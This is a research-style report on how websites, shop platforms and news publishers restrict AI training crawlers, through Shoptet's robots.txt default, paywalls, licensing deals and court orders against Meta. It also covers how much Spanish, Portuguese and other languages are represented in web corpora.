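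The Shoptet line may have little effect on training for now. It states a preference but does not disallow any crawler, so CCBot can keep copying the shops' pages, and most crawlers do not yet read Content Signals. These signals are the main mechanism in 81% of Czech opt-outs and 75% of Slovak ones. Common Crawl can therefore still collect most of the text that appears closed on the two lists, and companies can still train on it unless they choose to respect the line.

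### Platforms and the differences between countries

To estimate how much of the gap between countries comes from platforms, Lawenda used logistic regression, which gives each site a probability *p* of opting out:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b(country) + c(platform)

He first ran the model with the country alone, and a Czech site was 3.24 percentage points more likely to opt out than a German one. He then added the platform and calculated the average change in that probability, across all sites, if each site moved from Germany to the Czech Republic but kept its platform. The difference fell to 0.33 points, so 90% of the original difference is associated with platforms ((3.24 − 0.33) / 3.24).

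| Country | Gap with Germany, in points | Gap after adding platforms | Share that goes with platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 3.24 | 0.33 | 90% |
| Slovakia | 2.36 | 0.38 | 84% |
| Poland | 1.50 | 1.24 | 17% |
| Hungary | 0.45 | 0.38 | 16% |

The gaps are slightly larger than the published rates suggest because the models exclude PixelX's customers, most of whom raise the German rate. Lawenda gives the percentages for the Czech Republic and Slovakia, and the other two come from the same calculation using his figures.

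Platforms explain little of the Polish gap, but much of it may come from how he built the list. For Poland, he added domains from older crawls and from links on other sites. When he restricted Poland to the same three crawls as the other countries, its rate fell from 2.08% to 1.32%. In a fuller model that also adjusts for popularity and Cloudflare use, the gap with Germany fell from 0.97 points to 0.21.

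The 90% and 84% figures are probably somewhat too high. Lawenda recognises a Shoptet shop by its robots.txt file, so a merchant who has replaced the file is counted as having no platform. The models measure association, so they cannot prove that the platform caused the difference, although for Shoptet the dated release and the trial shop leave little doubt that it did.

National law could also explain some of the differences. All five countries apply the same European Union directive, which allows text and data mining unless the rights holder objects, but their national laws implement it differently. The Czech statute requires objections for online content to be machine-readable, while the Slovak statute doesn't specify a form. Sites in the two countries still opt out at similar rates, and the same shop platform dominates in both, which suggests that the platform market matters more than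 the wording of the law. But with only five countries, each with different laws and a different mix of platforms, Lawenda could not separate the effects of law and platforms.

### Sites and blocks that the count misses

CCBot obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks it soon drops out of Common Crawl's archive and any list of domains taken from it. Surveys that use these lists therefore tend to miss the sites they are trying to count. If the invented newspaper in Recife blocks CCBot this year, a researcher who works from next year's list will probably never visit it and will leave it out of the count of Brazilian opt-outs.

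Lawenda could measure this error in Slovakia, whose registry publishes all 493,505 of its domains. He drew 10,000 at random, and 7,787 answered. Of the 2,010 that were also on the Common Crawl list, 2.94% opted out, compared with 4.78% of the 5,777 that were not. Weighting the two groups by size gives the rate for the whole country:

0.258 × 2.94% + 0.742 × 4.78% ≈ 4.30%

The list therefore misses 1.36 of 4.30 percentage points, or about a third. Blocks on CCBot account for the difference. They appear on 2.75% of the sites not on the list and 0.35% of those on it, while other opt-outs are about equally common in both groups. Lawenda concedes that the list would undercount opt-outs almost by definition, since a crawler cannot record a site that blocks it, but the size of the undercount was previously unknown.

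The random sample also changes the Shoptet result. Vendor defaults account for 71% of opt-outs on the Slovak list but only 30% in the random sample. Removing them from the sample would leave a rate of about 3%, not 0.88%. The "three quarters of opt-outs" figure therefore applies only to the Slovak sites that Common Crawl holds, not to the Slovak web as a whole. The list readily includes busy shops but tends to miss sites that block CCBot. Of the 47 sampled sites with Cloudflare's managed file, which blocks CCBot, 46 were not on the list.

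About half of the 335 opt-outs in the random sample name CCBot, so roughly 2% of reachable Slovak sites opt out of Common Crawl. This share matters more for the supply of public training text than the overall opt-out rate does. No equivalent figure exists for the other four countries, whose registries do not publish their lists. The Polish data are consistent with the Slovak data, since 7.78% of the domains that Lawenda found through links opted out.

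Like the counts of news sites, Lawenda's crawl misses blocks at the network level. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, sent requests under the names of AI crawlers and found that 18.0% of reputable news sites appeared to block one of Anthropic's crawlers. If small firms in Central Europe use such blocks even a tenth as often, the true closure rate would be well above Lawenda's figures.

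### Why popular sites opt out more often

Lawenda matched his lists against Tranco, a ranking of the world's most popular domains. About 1% of the sites in each country are in the ranking, and they opt out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as the others. The ratio is smallest in the Czech Republic and Slovakia, where Shoptet's default raises the rate among small shops that rarely appear in the ranking. When the companies' templates are excluded, the ratio ranges from 6.5 to 15.9. Of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31.3% opt out.

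Some site owners probably do not opt out because they do not know about robots.txt. Liu and colleagues found that many of the artists they surveyed wanted to use it against AI crawlers once someone had explained it to them, so not having used it earlier did not mean that they consented. Others know about the file but cannot easily edit it. In *Feature request*, a post on the developer forum of the shop platform Shopify, a user complains that merchants cannot add a training opt-out without replacing the whole file that Shopify manages for them.

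Popular sites also have more to protect, and many belong to industries that watch crawlers closely. Zyte found that 66% of newspaper sites name at least five crawlers in robots.txt, compared with 23% of beauty sites. Lawenda's models adjust for country, platform and Cloudflare use but not for the kind of site, so part of the popularity gap may be a difference between industries. Some small owners may also allow crawlers in order to stay visible, as many publishers do. Lawenda's data cannot separate these reasons.

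Popular sites still account for only a small part of all opt-outs. If they make up 1% of sites and opt out 13 times as often as the rest, they produce about 12% of opt-outs. But they tend to hold far more text, so the share of text covered by an opt-out is probably well above the share of sites that opt out.

### Portuguese and Spanish national webs

Nobody appears to have published a comparable crawl of Brazil's .br, Portugal's .pt, Spain's .es, Mexico's .mx or Argentina's .ar. Lawenda knows of no earlier study that covers complete national lists anywhere. No count distinguishes platform defaults from owners' choices on Portuguese or Spanish sites.

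The closest substitute is Zyte's October 2025 survey of about 1,111 popular sites per country. At least one AI crawler was blocked by 14.3% of the sites for Spain, 13.4% for both Mexico and Argentina, and 12.3% for Brazil. The share blocking CCBot was 8.8% for Spain, 8.1% for Mexico and 8.0% for Brazil. For Portugal there is a looser measure, the share of sites that name an AI crawler in robots.txt, which was 16.1%, compared with 16.0% for Spain.

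Zyte found named blocks on a similar share of leading pages in Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries as in the rest of the world, where the figure was 12.7%, but its sampling method would make countries look alike even if their own sites differed a great deal. Zyte assigns a site to every country where it is popular, so Amazon can count as Brazilian, Mexican and Spanish at once. The sample's 22,138 sites produce 216,327 country records, an average of nearly ten countries per site. The results for Brazil describe what people there visit, and many of those sites belong to foreign companies that publish in several languages. Differences of two points could also be due to chance in samples of this size.

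In Lawenda's five countries, rates based on a list of leading sites would have been several times too high, and the list would have missed most of the Shoptet shops. A Brazilian or Spanish platform could have a similar default, and it would not show up in any published figure.

### One company's default in a small language

A platform can open or close thousands of sites to crawlers in a single release. English text comes from so many platforms and countries that one regional company's setting hardly affects the total. Slovak has far fewer sites, and a Belgian-owned Czech company writes the robots.txt files for many Slovak online shops. Smaller languages are therefore more exposed to such decisions, even if their site owners want the same things as site owners elsewhere.

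How much a model would lose depends on what the platform hosts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small language has 10 billion tokens of usable web text, including 1 billion from shops and 1 billion from regional newspapers. If a shop platform closes 60% of the shop text, the corpus shrinks by 6%. Most of the lost text is product descriptions, which repeat from shop to shop and contain little about courts or elections. If one hosting company serves nearly all the regional newspapers and its default closes 95% of their text, the corpus shrinks by 9.5%, only slightly more, but the model loses most of what anyone wrote about local councils, strikes and bus fares. Lawenda's evidence is about shop platforms. He found no default that closes a country's newspapers, and he did not measure how much text the sites he studied hold.

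Shoptet's default could soon have more effect, because the company already controls the file and could add the shared opt-out that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have promised to honour. Thousands of Czech and Slovak shops would then refuse training in a form that those companies act on, without any merchant deciding to. According to Lawenda, it is still unsettled whether such a default legally counts as the rights holder's own objection. A company that wanted the text would have a reason to argue that it does not.

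## Paywalls, licences and court rulings outside English

A site can be closed even if its robots.txt file admits every crawler. Its articles may require a login, or a court may have ordered one company to stay off the site, and a count of opt-outs would miss both. Newspapers use such barriers far more than web shops do, so the barriers affect much of the text from which a model could learn about a country's politics and daily life.

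### What a paywall hides from a crawler

With a *hard* paywall, the newspaper's server checks for a subscription before it sends the article. A crawler without one receives the headline and perhaps the first paragraph. A *metered* paywall gives everyone a few free articles a month, usually counted with a cookie, a small file in the reader's browser. A crawler that keeps no cookies looks like a new reader on every visit, so it can copy the whole site. Some sites send the full text to every visitor and then hide it with a script. Common Crawl's CCBot does not run scripts, so it copies the hidden text. A *registration* wall requires a free account. If the server enforces this requirement, the wall blocks ordinary crawlers as effectively as a hard paywall.

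Many publishers also deliberately let Googlebot through their paywalls so that Google can index the full article. A scraper that uses Googlebot's name can get through too, unless the server checks network addresses.

If the invented Recife newspaper put up a hard paywall, Common Crawl would still hold a page for its article on bus fares, but the page would contain only a headline and a sentence or two. A corpus builder's filters would probably discard it as too short. The loss would not show up in the paper's robots.txt file or in the number of its pages in the archive.

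### Where readers pay for news

Nobody seems to have counted paywalls across Portuguese- and Spanish-language outlets. The nearest substitute is the share of people who pay for online news. The Reuters Institute measures this every year in its Digital News Report, a survey of internet users in 48 countries.

Norwegians are the most likely to pay for online news, although the Reuters Institute saw no growth there in 2026. The University of Navarra, which analyses the Spanish results, gives 40% for Norway, 32% for Sweden and 9% for Spain, against an average of 15% across 42 countries. In Portugal, the share fell two points to 10% in the Institute's 2025 report, according to the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2025), and then to 8% in the 2026 report, according to The Portugal Post (2026). The Polish media site Reporterzy.info cites 17% for Brazil from the 2025 report, in which the United States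 had 20%. The journalism blog One Man and His Blog (2026), which covered the launch of the 2026 report, gives 10% for Britain.

These figures do not split between English and other languages, since Britain is close to Spain and Norway is far above the United States. If paywalls are more common where more readers pay, they close more of the news in Norwegian than in Portuguese or Spanish. That assumption is doubtful, because a newspaper can have a strict paywall and hardly any subscribers. The Brazilian figure needs extra care because an online survey over-represents city dwellers in a country where many poorer people have limited internet access.

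A low rate of payment also affects how a newspaper makes money. Adepa's *Plataformas, inteligencia artificial y sostenibilidad del periodismo*, a June 2026 speech by the Argentine newspaper publishers' association, describes Latin American outlets, above all regional and local ones, as dependent on traffic and on automated advertising that brings in less and less. Only a few have turned visitors into subscribers. Outlets that depend on traffic have reason to keep their articles free to read, and crawlers can usually open articles that readers can open without subscribing.

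### Which publishers have sold their text

A publisher that closes its site may still sell the text. Most of the known deals are with English-language publishers, including the Associated Press, the *Financial Times*, News Corp and the *Washington Post*, which have all signed with OpenAI. Company announcements up to the end of 2025 show fewer major deals in other languages. The list is not exhaustive, and some companies may have signed other deals without announcing them.

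| Language | Publisher | AI company | Announced | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Axel Springer | OpenAI | 2023 | Training and answers |
| French | *Le Monde* | OpenAI | 2024 | Training and answers |
| Spanish | Prisa Media (Spain) | OpenAI | 2024 | Training and answers |
| Norwegian, Swedish | Schibsted | OpenAI | 2025 | Answers |
| Six languages, with Spanish and Portuguese | Agence France-Presse | Mistral | 2025 | Answers |
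| Spanish | Infobae (Argentina) | Google | 2025 | Pilot in Google News |
| Portuguese | *Folha de S.Paulo* (Brazil) | Google | 2025 | Pilot in Google News |
| Portuguese | *Estadão* (Brazil) | Google | 2025 | Current news for Gemini |

Adepa complains that AI companies have passed over Latin America. It says they have signed no comprehensive agreement with any outlet in the region, meaning one that pays for everything journalism gives a model, including the archive, the language and the current news. According to Adepa, there are only narrow trials and revenue-sharing schemes of uncertain or no value, which publishers accept because they are short of money.

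The announced deals support the complaint in that strict form, since the only three publishers in the table that sold text for both training and answers are European. The broader claim that AI companies have ignored Latin America is overstated, because Google chose two publishers from the region for a pilot with only a handful of members. Several European deals would also fail the strict standard, including those with Schibsted and Agence France-Presse, which cover only answers.

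OpenAI's licensed Spanish text comes from Prisa, a company in Madrid. Prisa's main newspaper, *El País*, has an edition for the Americas, so the deal includes some reporting from Mexico City and Bogotá, but it is unlikely to cover provincial politics in Argentina. Adepa similarly insists that each country and locality has its own conflicts and institutions, and that no regional average can stand in for them.

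The lack of licensing deals has not kept Latin American text out of models so far. Most of the region's sites appear to be open, so AI companies can collect their articles for free. Adepa itself describes publishers as silent, free suppliers of data. The publishers' complaint is therefore about money, and would be about missing text only if they closed their sites and still found no buyer.

### What ANJ advised Brazilian newspapers to do

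Besides the machine-readable signals described earlier, ANJ's July 2026 guide passes on advice from the World Association of News Publishers to manage bots at the network level, through Cloudflare or a competitor, and to hire specialists to spot crawlers that hide their identity. The guide presents these measures as a necessary cost of taking part in the market.

ANJ also supplies a clause for newspapers' terms of service. It forbids automated collection for training, as well as retrieval, including the use of excerpts or summaries to answer a question, even after the model has been trained. This is much wider than the training opt-out that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have promised to honour.

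The guide's remaining advice prepares members to bargain or sue. It tells them to catalogue their archives, keep examples of unauthorised use, and measure what each company takes. In June 2026 ANJ's board authorised lawsuits on members' behalf, subject to a full membership vote in August, and any member could stay out. For small and medium-sized publishers, the guide recommends firms that turn archives into datasets and leave the publisher 70% or 80% of the revenue. It says these partnerships bring 10 to 30 times more value but gives no evidence.

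The Brazilian newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* sued OpenAI in São Paulo in August 2025 for unfair competition and copyright infringement. It asked the court to stop the collection of its articles and award compensation. Adepa cites the case as a sign that publishers in the region are escalating. *Folha* is also selling to Google through the company's pilot.

### The rulings against Meta's terms

In October 2026 Meta proposed new terms for business accounts. Ortutay and Ciobanu (2026), in *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping*, report that the terms would let Meta use bots to "index, cache, analyze, collect, retrieve, or crawl" websites associated with an account, without payment. A newspaper that accepted them would presumably have undercut any robots.txt rule it had against Meta, because it would have agreed to the crawling by contract.

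Meta replied that it wanted accurate product information for its advertisements and recommendations, and that the change was not about scraping news sites. *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) reports that on 16 October Meta deleted the word "train" and limited the use of the material to advertising and business products. Publishers did not trust the new wording. The head of the Association of American Publishers argued that by asking for consent, Meta was conceding that it needed permission.

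The first ruling came from Norway. *Schibsted och NRK drar Meta inför rätta* (Colliander, 2026) reports that ten media companies, including Schibsted and the broadcasters NRK and TV 2, went to court because they feared that Meta could take all their journalism, even articles behind paywalls. Ortutay and Ciobanu put the number at 180. On 28 October the Oslo District Court forbade Meta's Irish subsidiary to put the changes into effect until a final decision on whether they are lawful, according to the court's wording quoted in NTB's *Norske medier vant fram med krav mot Meta i retten* (2026). The chair of the Norwegian publishers' association said the judges had agreed that Meta dominates its market and that the terms were unreasonable. This suggests that the case depended on market power, though she was speaking for the winning side.

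The Brazilian order of 3 November goes further. ANJ and the national associations of broadcasters and magazine publishers had applied for it together, and Judge Guilherme Madeira Dezem granted it before hearing Meta. Rijo (2026), in *Meta faces R$1m daily fine if it scrapes Brazilian media sites*, sets out its four parts from an English translation:

1. It suspends the crawling clause for the associations' members until the final judgment.
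2. Meta must keep the members' accounts running normally even if they reject the clause.
3. Meta may not crawl the members' sites, whether directly or through others, or use their content to train or run its AI systems.
4. Each day of disobedience costs one million reais, up to 100 million.

The third part also bans the use of "test credentials", which would let a program log in and read paywalled content. *Court orders Meta to halt training on Brazilian media content* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the judge accepted that the harm would be irreversible once Meta had trained on the articles, and that he called the exchange of free content for access to the platforms "a manifest abuse of rights". ANJ's own report, *Justiça proíbe Meta de usar conteúdo jornalístico sem autorização* (Gama, 2026), says the judge found signs of copyright infringement and contractual abuse.

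Both orders are provisional, and neither settles whether a company may train on news that anyone can read online. The Norwegian order stops a change to a contract. The Brazilian ban on crawling creates a new kind of closure, because it closes thousands of outlets to one company without any change to their sites. The ban does not bind OpenAI or Google, and it does not protect a Recife newspaper outside the three associations.

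Meta shelved the new terms indefinitely on 5 November. This leaves little for the first part of the Brazilian order to suspend, but the ban on crawling does not depend on the terms. Shelving them also did not fully protect publishers elsewhere. Southern (2026), in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*, points out that Meta's existing advertising terms already let it crawl advertisers' sites, including for training. A Spanish newspaper that advertises on Facebook may therefore have permitted crawling that its robots.txt file disallows.

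### What the law assumes when an owner is silent

The European Union directive that applies in Lawenda's five countries also binds Spain and Portugal, but not Brazil. Its Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, mine text and data from works they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has reserved this use "in an appropriate manner", which for online content means something like a machine-readable signal. Spain adopted the rule in 2021 and Portugal in 2023.

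The first condition, lawful access, already protects articles behind a hard paywall from crawlers without a subscription, so the publisher need not add an opt-out to keep its rights. The second condition requires the owner of an open site to opt out. If a local newspaper in Coimbra doesn't, an AI company may mine its site. A separate article of the directive lets universities and other research organisations mine works for scientific research even where the owner has opted out. This gives public institutions in Lisbon or Barcelona some room to build corpora that a company could not, although several national projects have chosen to train models on licensed text.

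Brazilian copyright law contains no general exception of this kind for companies. The São Paulo judge stressed that anyone who reproduces a protected work or exploits it commercially needs the owner's authorisation, and Adepa reads Argentina's law the same way. On that reading, if neither a Recife newspaper nor a Coimbra one has said anything about AI use, a company needs permission from the Recife newspaper but not from the Coimbra one, although a robots.txt count records both as open. The 7.2% blocking rate for Brazilian news sites is therefore a poor measure of how much Brazilian news an AI company may lawfully use.

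However, crawlers follow the rules in a site's files, and an unenforced legal right does not keep a page out of a corpus. The shared opt-out of October 2026 appears to treat the absence of a rule as permission, which in effect extends the European default to Brazil. A Brazilian publisher that relies on its copyright and writes no rule will probably have its text used for training and have to sue afterwards.

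A new law could change this. In December 2024 Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill that would require developers to disclose the protected works they train on, respect owners' refusals and pay for commercial use. The bill then went to the lower house, and in July 2026 ANJ was still lobbying Congress for a law that respects copyright. Brazil's competition authority opened a case in April 2026 over Google's use of news content, and ANJ wants the authority to extend it to AI companies.

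### Income for newsrooms or text for models

Publishers defend closure as a way to keep local journalism alive. Lene Eltvik Vindfeld, chair of the Norwegian association, argues in AFP's *Norway media take legal action to block Meta from using content* (2026) that Meta uses publishers' investments to build AI services that compete with the publishers. If readers get the news from a chatbot and the newspaper earns nothing, there will eventually be no new reporting for anyone to crawl. Schibsted's conduct fits this argument. It sold its journalism to OpenAI, then went to court when Meta tried to get the same journalism for free. Free use by Meta would have lowered the price for every later buyer.

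The opposite worry is that if newspapers close their sites to AI companies without selling them access, models lose local text and the newspapers get nothing in return. Some of the best support for this comes from publishers. Adepa says that AI will be reliable only if it draws on the right sources in each place, and that models make more errors without journalism. If so, a Brazilian who asks a chatbot about a state election may get a less reliable answer when Brazilian newspapers close their sites to AI companies.

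The two views disagree mainly about whether an AI company will pay for a newspaper's text or do without it once the text is no longer free. The deals so far suggest that companies pay one or two large publishers in a language and do without the others. Norwegian newspapers have a good case for closing their text to AI companies, since they have paying readers to protect and at least one has already found a buyer for its text. A regional paper in Argentina or north-eastern Brazil has few subscribers and no offer, and blocking a training crawler will not bring back the visitors it has lost to chatbots. Closing its text would, on its own, probably leave models with less local knowledge without funding any more reporting.

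Small news outlets could improve their chances of a deal or court protection by acting together. ANJ, the Brazilian newspaper association, warns members that suing alone is rarely the best strategy, and it wants AI companies to make deals with more than a few large titles. The São Paulo order shows that an association can win protection for outlets that have no lawyer or developer. But if ANJ won similar orders against the other AI companies and they chose not to pay, Portuguese text from thousands of Brazilian outlets could drop out of future training at once, including text from outlets that would have preferred to stay in.

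## Studies of how much of each language is online

If thousands of Brazilian outlets dropped out of future training data, the effect on models would depend on how much other Portuguese text remained. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to measure how far each language has moved online. Most have used proxies for the amount of text, such as software support or the number of datasets, because nobody can count everything written in a language.

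### Digital use, software support and datasets

In *Digital Language Death*, Kornai (2013) tried to find which languages people use to communicate online. There is no public record of how many messages and posts people write in each language, so he relied on traces such as web text, Wikipedia articles, spellcheckers and support from Apple and Microsoft. He chose clear examples of four classes by hand. "Thriving" languages included Spanish and Portuguese, and "vital" ones included Slovak and Guaraní, an indigenous language of Paraguay. "Heritage" languages, such as Sanskrit, have texts online but no native speakers who chat in them, and "still" languages have no detectable online presence. He then trained statistical classifiers on these examples and applied them to about 8,400 languages.

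The classifiers labeled more than 96% of the languages as digitally dead. About 170 languages (2%) had moved online or were doing so, and another 140 were borderline. Kornai used Spanish and Portuguese as examples of the top class, so their high rank is an assumption of the method, though few people would dispute that rank.

Official support for a language does not guarantee much text. Norwegian has two official written forms, and Kornai cites estimates of seven Bokmål users for every Nynorsk user. His crawl of Norwegian sites found 1,620 million words of Bokmål and 26 million of Nynorsk, a ratio of 62 to 1. The ratio seems to have lasted, since the word counts in *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), from crawls up to April 2024, give about 61 to 1.

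Simons, Thomas and White (2022), in *Assessing Digital Language Support on a Global Scale*, objected that Kornai had mixed up how well scholars have archived a language, how much people use it online, and how well software supports it. They measured only software support. Their program read the lists of supported languages on the websites of 143 digital tools, from keyboards and spellcheckers to machine translation and voice assistants, and matched them to 7,829 languages.

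The tools form a rough ladder, because a language with a voice assistant nearly always has a spellchecker, while the reverse is often untrue. Simons and his co-authors tested the ladder with a coefficient that compares the exceptions they found with the number they would expect if the tools were unrelated:

H = 1 − (observed exceptions / expected exceptions)

The 28-step scale scored 0.825, and a value above 0.5 indicates a strong scale. A language has an even chance of having its first spellchecker once it has reached about four other steps, but it needs about 23 for an even chance of having its first voice assistant.

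| Level | Languages | Typical support |
|---|---|---|
| Thriving | 33 | Everything below, plus voice assistants |
| Vital | 95 | Several tools of each kind below, and some speech processing |
| Ascending | 401 | Some spellchecking, translated menus or machine translation |
| Emerging | 3,304 | Some content, or a keyboard and fonts |
| Still | 3,996 | None |

The class descriptions are based on *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024). Hungarian is in the top class, so Spanish and Portuguese almost certainly are too. The scale is a poor measure of how much people write. Latin ranked 80th in the world, while Aimaq, an Afghan language with nearly two million speakers, scored zero.

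Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, came closer to measuring training material. They estimated each language's raw text from its number of Wikipedia pages, and its labelled datasets (texts that people have annotated for a task such as translation) from its entries in two research catalogues. They then sorted the languages into six classes. Class 0 holds 2,191 languages, 88% of those studied, with almost no raw text or labelled datasets. Class 5 has seven, including English and Spanish. Portuguese is in class 4, whose languages have about as much raw text as those in class 5 but fewer labelled datasets.

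The European Language Equality project scores Europe's languages on their technology and circumstances such as funding and policy. *Are Multilingual Language Models an Off-ramp for Under-resourced Languages?* (2025) traces the project's concern to a 2012 assessment that at least 21 European languages were in danger of "digital extinction". The scores draw on a catalogue of tools and datasets, so they are a poor guide to how much web text a language has. Document counts in FineWeb-2 are a better guide for the languages of Spain and Portugal. Spanish has 441.3 million documents, Portuguese 199.7 million, Catalan 17.1 million, Galician 2.5 million and Basque 1.6 million. If one platform's default closed a million pages in each language, Spanish would lose 0.2% of its documents and Basque more than 60%.

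### Updates from 2025 and 2026

The gap between languages has grown since these studies, at least in the number of models. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models and datasets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, each December from 2020 to 2025. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while the languages at the bottom gained about four each.

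They ranked languages by number of models and found that the number falls with rank *r* roughly as

models ∝ r^−α

Across the first 116 languages, the number of models falls with rank as a power law with exponent α = 0.89, which predicts that the tenth language has about 13% as many models as the first. English has about ten times as many models as this curve predicts. Beyond rank 116, α rises to 1.69, so each doubling of rank cuts the number of models by about 69%. Most of the first 116 languages are official languages of a state or an international body.

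The number of speakers explains only about 30% of the variation in how many models a language has. In the fitted statistical model, a language with twice as many speakers has about 24% more models. Breton, with 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with 31 million. Occhini and colleagues stress that an uploaded model is evidence of effort and may not work well. Spanish has many models and is among the four languages that dominate development.

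It is harder to tell whether software support has improved. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for 30 languages, uses the scale that Simons and his co-authors designed. It warns that the scale's publisher collects the data again for each edition, from a growing list of tools. A language can therefore change level because the list changed. *M-GATE* also treats the 2020 classes as out of date and adds each language's share of Common Crawl pages.

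*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) compares a language's strength in daily life with its presence in large digital collections. It uses the term "Invisible Giants" for languages that are above the median for strength in daily life but below the median for digital presence. The digital median is low if the sample includes most of the world's languages, since about half have no software support. Guaraní, which has its own Wikipedia, could exceed that median and so appear well represented.

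### Text per speaker

Even English's share of the web depends on how it is measured. W3Techs (2026) found English on 49.7% of websites in June 2026, ahead of Spanish (6.1%) and German (6.0%). OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 First Run on Tranco Series* (2026), from a group that studies languages on the internet, puts English at only 22% of pages on the million most visited sites. Much of the difference comes from sites in several languages. According to OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), a third of those sites are multilingual, averaging seven languages each. A hotel chain's site with an English home page and six translations can count as one English site or as seven language versions, one of them English.

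The lower figure may more accurately describe what readers can find. It is less useful for measuring local knowledge, because the Portuguese version of a hotel site, which may be machine-translated, contains little about Brazil or Portugal.

FineWeb-2 counts documents and words after cleaning, so its totals are closer to what a model learns from. The table divides these totals by rounded estimates of the number of native speakers.

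| Language | Documents (millions) | Words (billions) | Native speakers (millions) | Documents per speaker | Words per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 45.4 | 28.1 | 6 | 7.6 | 4,700 |
| Spanish | 441.3 | 261.5 | 480 | 0.92 | 540 |
| Portuguese | 199.7 | 109.5 | 250 | 0.80 | 440 |
| Hindi | 22.1 | 11.2 | 350 | 0.06 | 30 |

Spanish has almost ten times as many documents as Danish, but Danish has about eight times as many per speaker. Hindi has about a fifteenth as many per speaker as Spanish, partly because Indians publish a great deal in English. Speaker numbers are uncertain. EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization*, which plots them against FineWeb words, warns that its sources differ on whether to include second-language speakers. Including these speakers would lower the per-speaker figures for Spanish and Hindi but leave the order unchanged.

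EleutherAI estimates the English counterpart, FineWeb, at 11.5 trillion words, or 44 times the Spanish total. This ratio overstates the gap because FineWeb's makers removed duplicates only within each crawl, while FineWeb-2's makers removed them across all crawls. A page that stayed online for years can therefore count many times in English but only once in Spanish. Even so, no plausible correction would bring the Spanish total close to the English one.

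Both the total amount of text in a language and the amount per speaker matter. A model learns grammar and style from the total, and 260 billion words of Spanish are probably enough for that even after heavy closure. Local knowledge depends more on text per speaker, because a larger population has more towns, courts, schools and bus routes to cover. Spanish and Portuguese can therefore lose much less text before local knowledge suffers than one would expect from their totals. Catalan and Basque have more text per speaker than Spanish, but their totals are so small that closure could also affect how well a model writes them.

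### Countries within Spanish and Portuguese

FineWeb-2 does not separate countries within a language, so its totals don't show how vocabulary, as well as facts, differs between them. In Portuguese, a bus is an *ônibus* in Recife and an *autocarro* in Lisbon, and many people in Maputo call it a *machimbombo*. A model trained mostly on Brazilian pages may use *ônibus* for all three cities.

The best available clue to a page's country is the ending of its web address. Common Crawl publishes how many pages it collects under each ending, and the table uses the March 2025 crawl and rounded populations. Bolivia, Angola and Mozambique are missing from the published list. The smallest entries on that list have about 1.4 million pages, so the table uses that number as the upper limit for these three countries.

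| Country | Pages (millions) | Population (millions) | Pages per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 24.2 | 49 | 49 |
| Chile | 6.5 | 20 | 33 |
| Argentina | 8.9 | 46 | 19 |
| Mexico | 8.3 | 130 | 6 |
| Peru | 2.2 | 34 | 6 |
| Bolivia | under 1.4 | 12 | under 12 |
| Portugal | 8.4 | 10.7 | 79 |
| Brazil | 43.6 | 212 | 21 |
| Angola | under 1.4 | 38 | under 4 |
| Mozambique | under 1.4 | 35 | under 4 |

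Spain has about a tenth of the world's native Spanish speakers, but its domain has nearly three times as many pages as Mexico's. Brazil's domain has 84% of the pages under the Brazilian and Portuguese domains combined, but per person, Portugal has about four times as many pages as Brazil and at least twenty times as many as Angola or Mozambique.

These ratios are rough, because Common Crawl cannot assign .com pages to a region, and .com supplied 44% of all pages in the March 2025 crawl. This affects Spanish more than some other languages. W3Techs found Spanish on 6.6% of .com sites and German on only 1.5%, although the two languages have almost equal shares of the web as a whole. Many Spanish-language publishers evidently prefer .com, and if that preference is stronger in Mexico than in Spain, the table exaggerates Spain's lead. Colombia is missing from the table because companies all over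 the world use its domain ending, .co. Some of Spain's pages are in Catalan, Basque, Galician or English.

Mexico would need about eight times as many pages to match Spain per person, and .com sites might make up much of the difference. They are less likely to close the gap between Portugal and its former colonies in Africa. An Angolan who asks a chatbot in Portuguese about a court procedure is probably relying on a model trained on Portuguese text from Brazil and Portugal, with little about Angola.

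### Indigenous languages of Latin America

Quechua and Guaraní have millions of speakers each, yet no indigenous language of the Americas is among the 80 largest in FineWeb-2. Each must therefore have less than about 2.4 gigabytes of text there, compared with 1,320 for Spanish and 3.9 for Latin. Guaraní can have a very small corpus and still be "vital" in Kornai's classification, because that label shows only that people use the language online. Smaller languages have even less text. Joshi and colleagues put Popoloca, from Mexico, and Bora, from the Peruvian Amazon, in class 0.

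The available text often comes from very few sources. Penedo and colleagues found that in 70% of FineWeb-2's 1,868 corpora (one for each combination of language and script), more than half of the documents came from Bible or Wikipedia sites. Some of the rest may be in the wrong language. When a small language resembles a large one, the program that identifies languages can mislabel so much text that over 90% of the small language's supposed corpus is in the large one. Penedo and colleagues reduced this contamination by looking for words that are common in the small language and rare elsewhere.

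A new rule against crawling at a Mexican or Peruvian newspaper, which probably publishes in Spanish, would therefore hardly affect these languages. But some religious publishers host Bible translations in hundreds of languages, and such a rule at one of them could remove most of the text in many of these languages at once. The remaining text would teach a model little about daily life in any case. Common Crawl has asked speakers of languages other than English to suggest sites to crawl, which could add more varied text, though only from sites that admit its crawler.

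### Presence and permission

None of these measures records whether sites allow AI companies to use their text. If every newspaper in Brazil blocked training crawlers, Portuguese would still have spellcheckers, voice assistants and Wikipedia, and its rank on all the scales would stay the same. In 2026, Shoptet's new default added an opt-out to thousands of Czech and Slovak online shops without changing the vitality of either language. Kornai and Joshi's team also relied heavily on Wikipedia, which anyone may reuse under a free licence, so their scores are least sensitive to the kinds of site that are restricting AI use.

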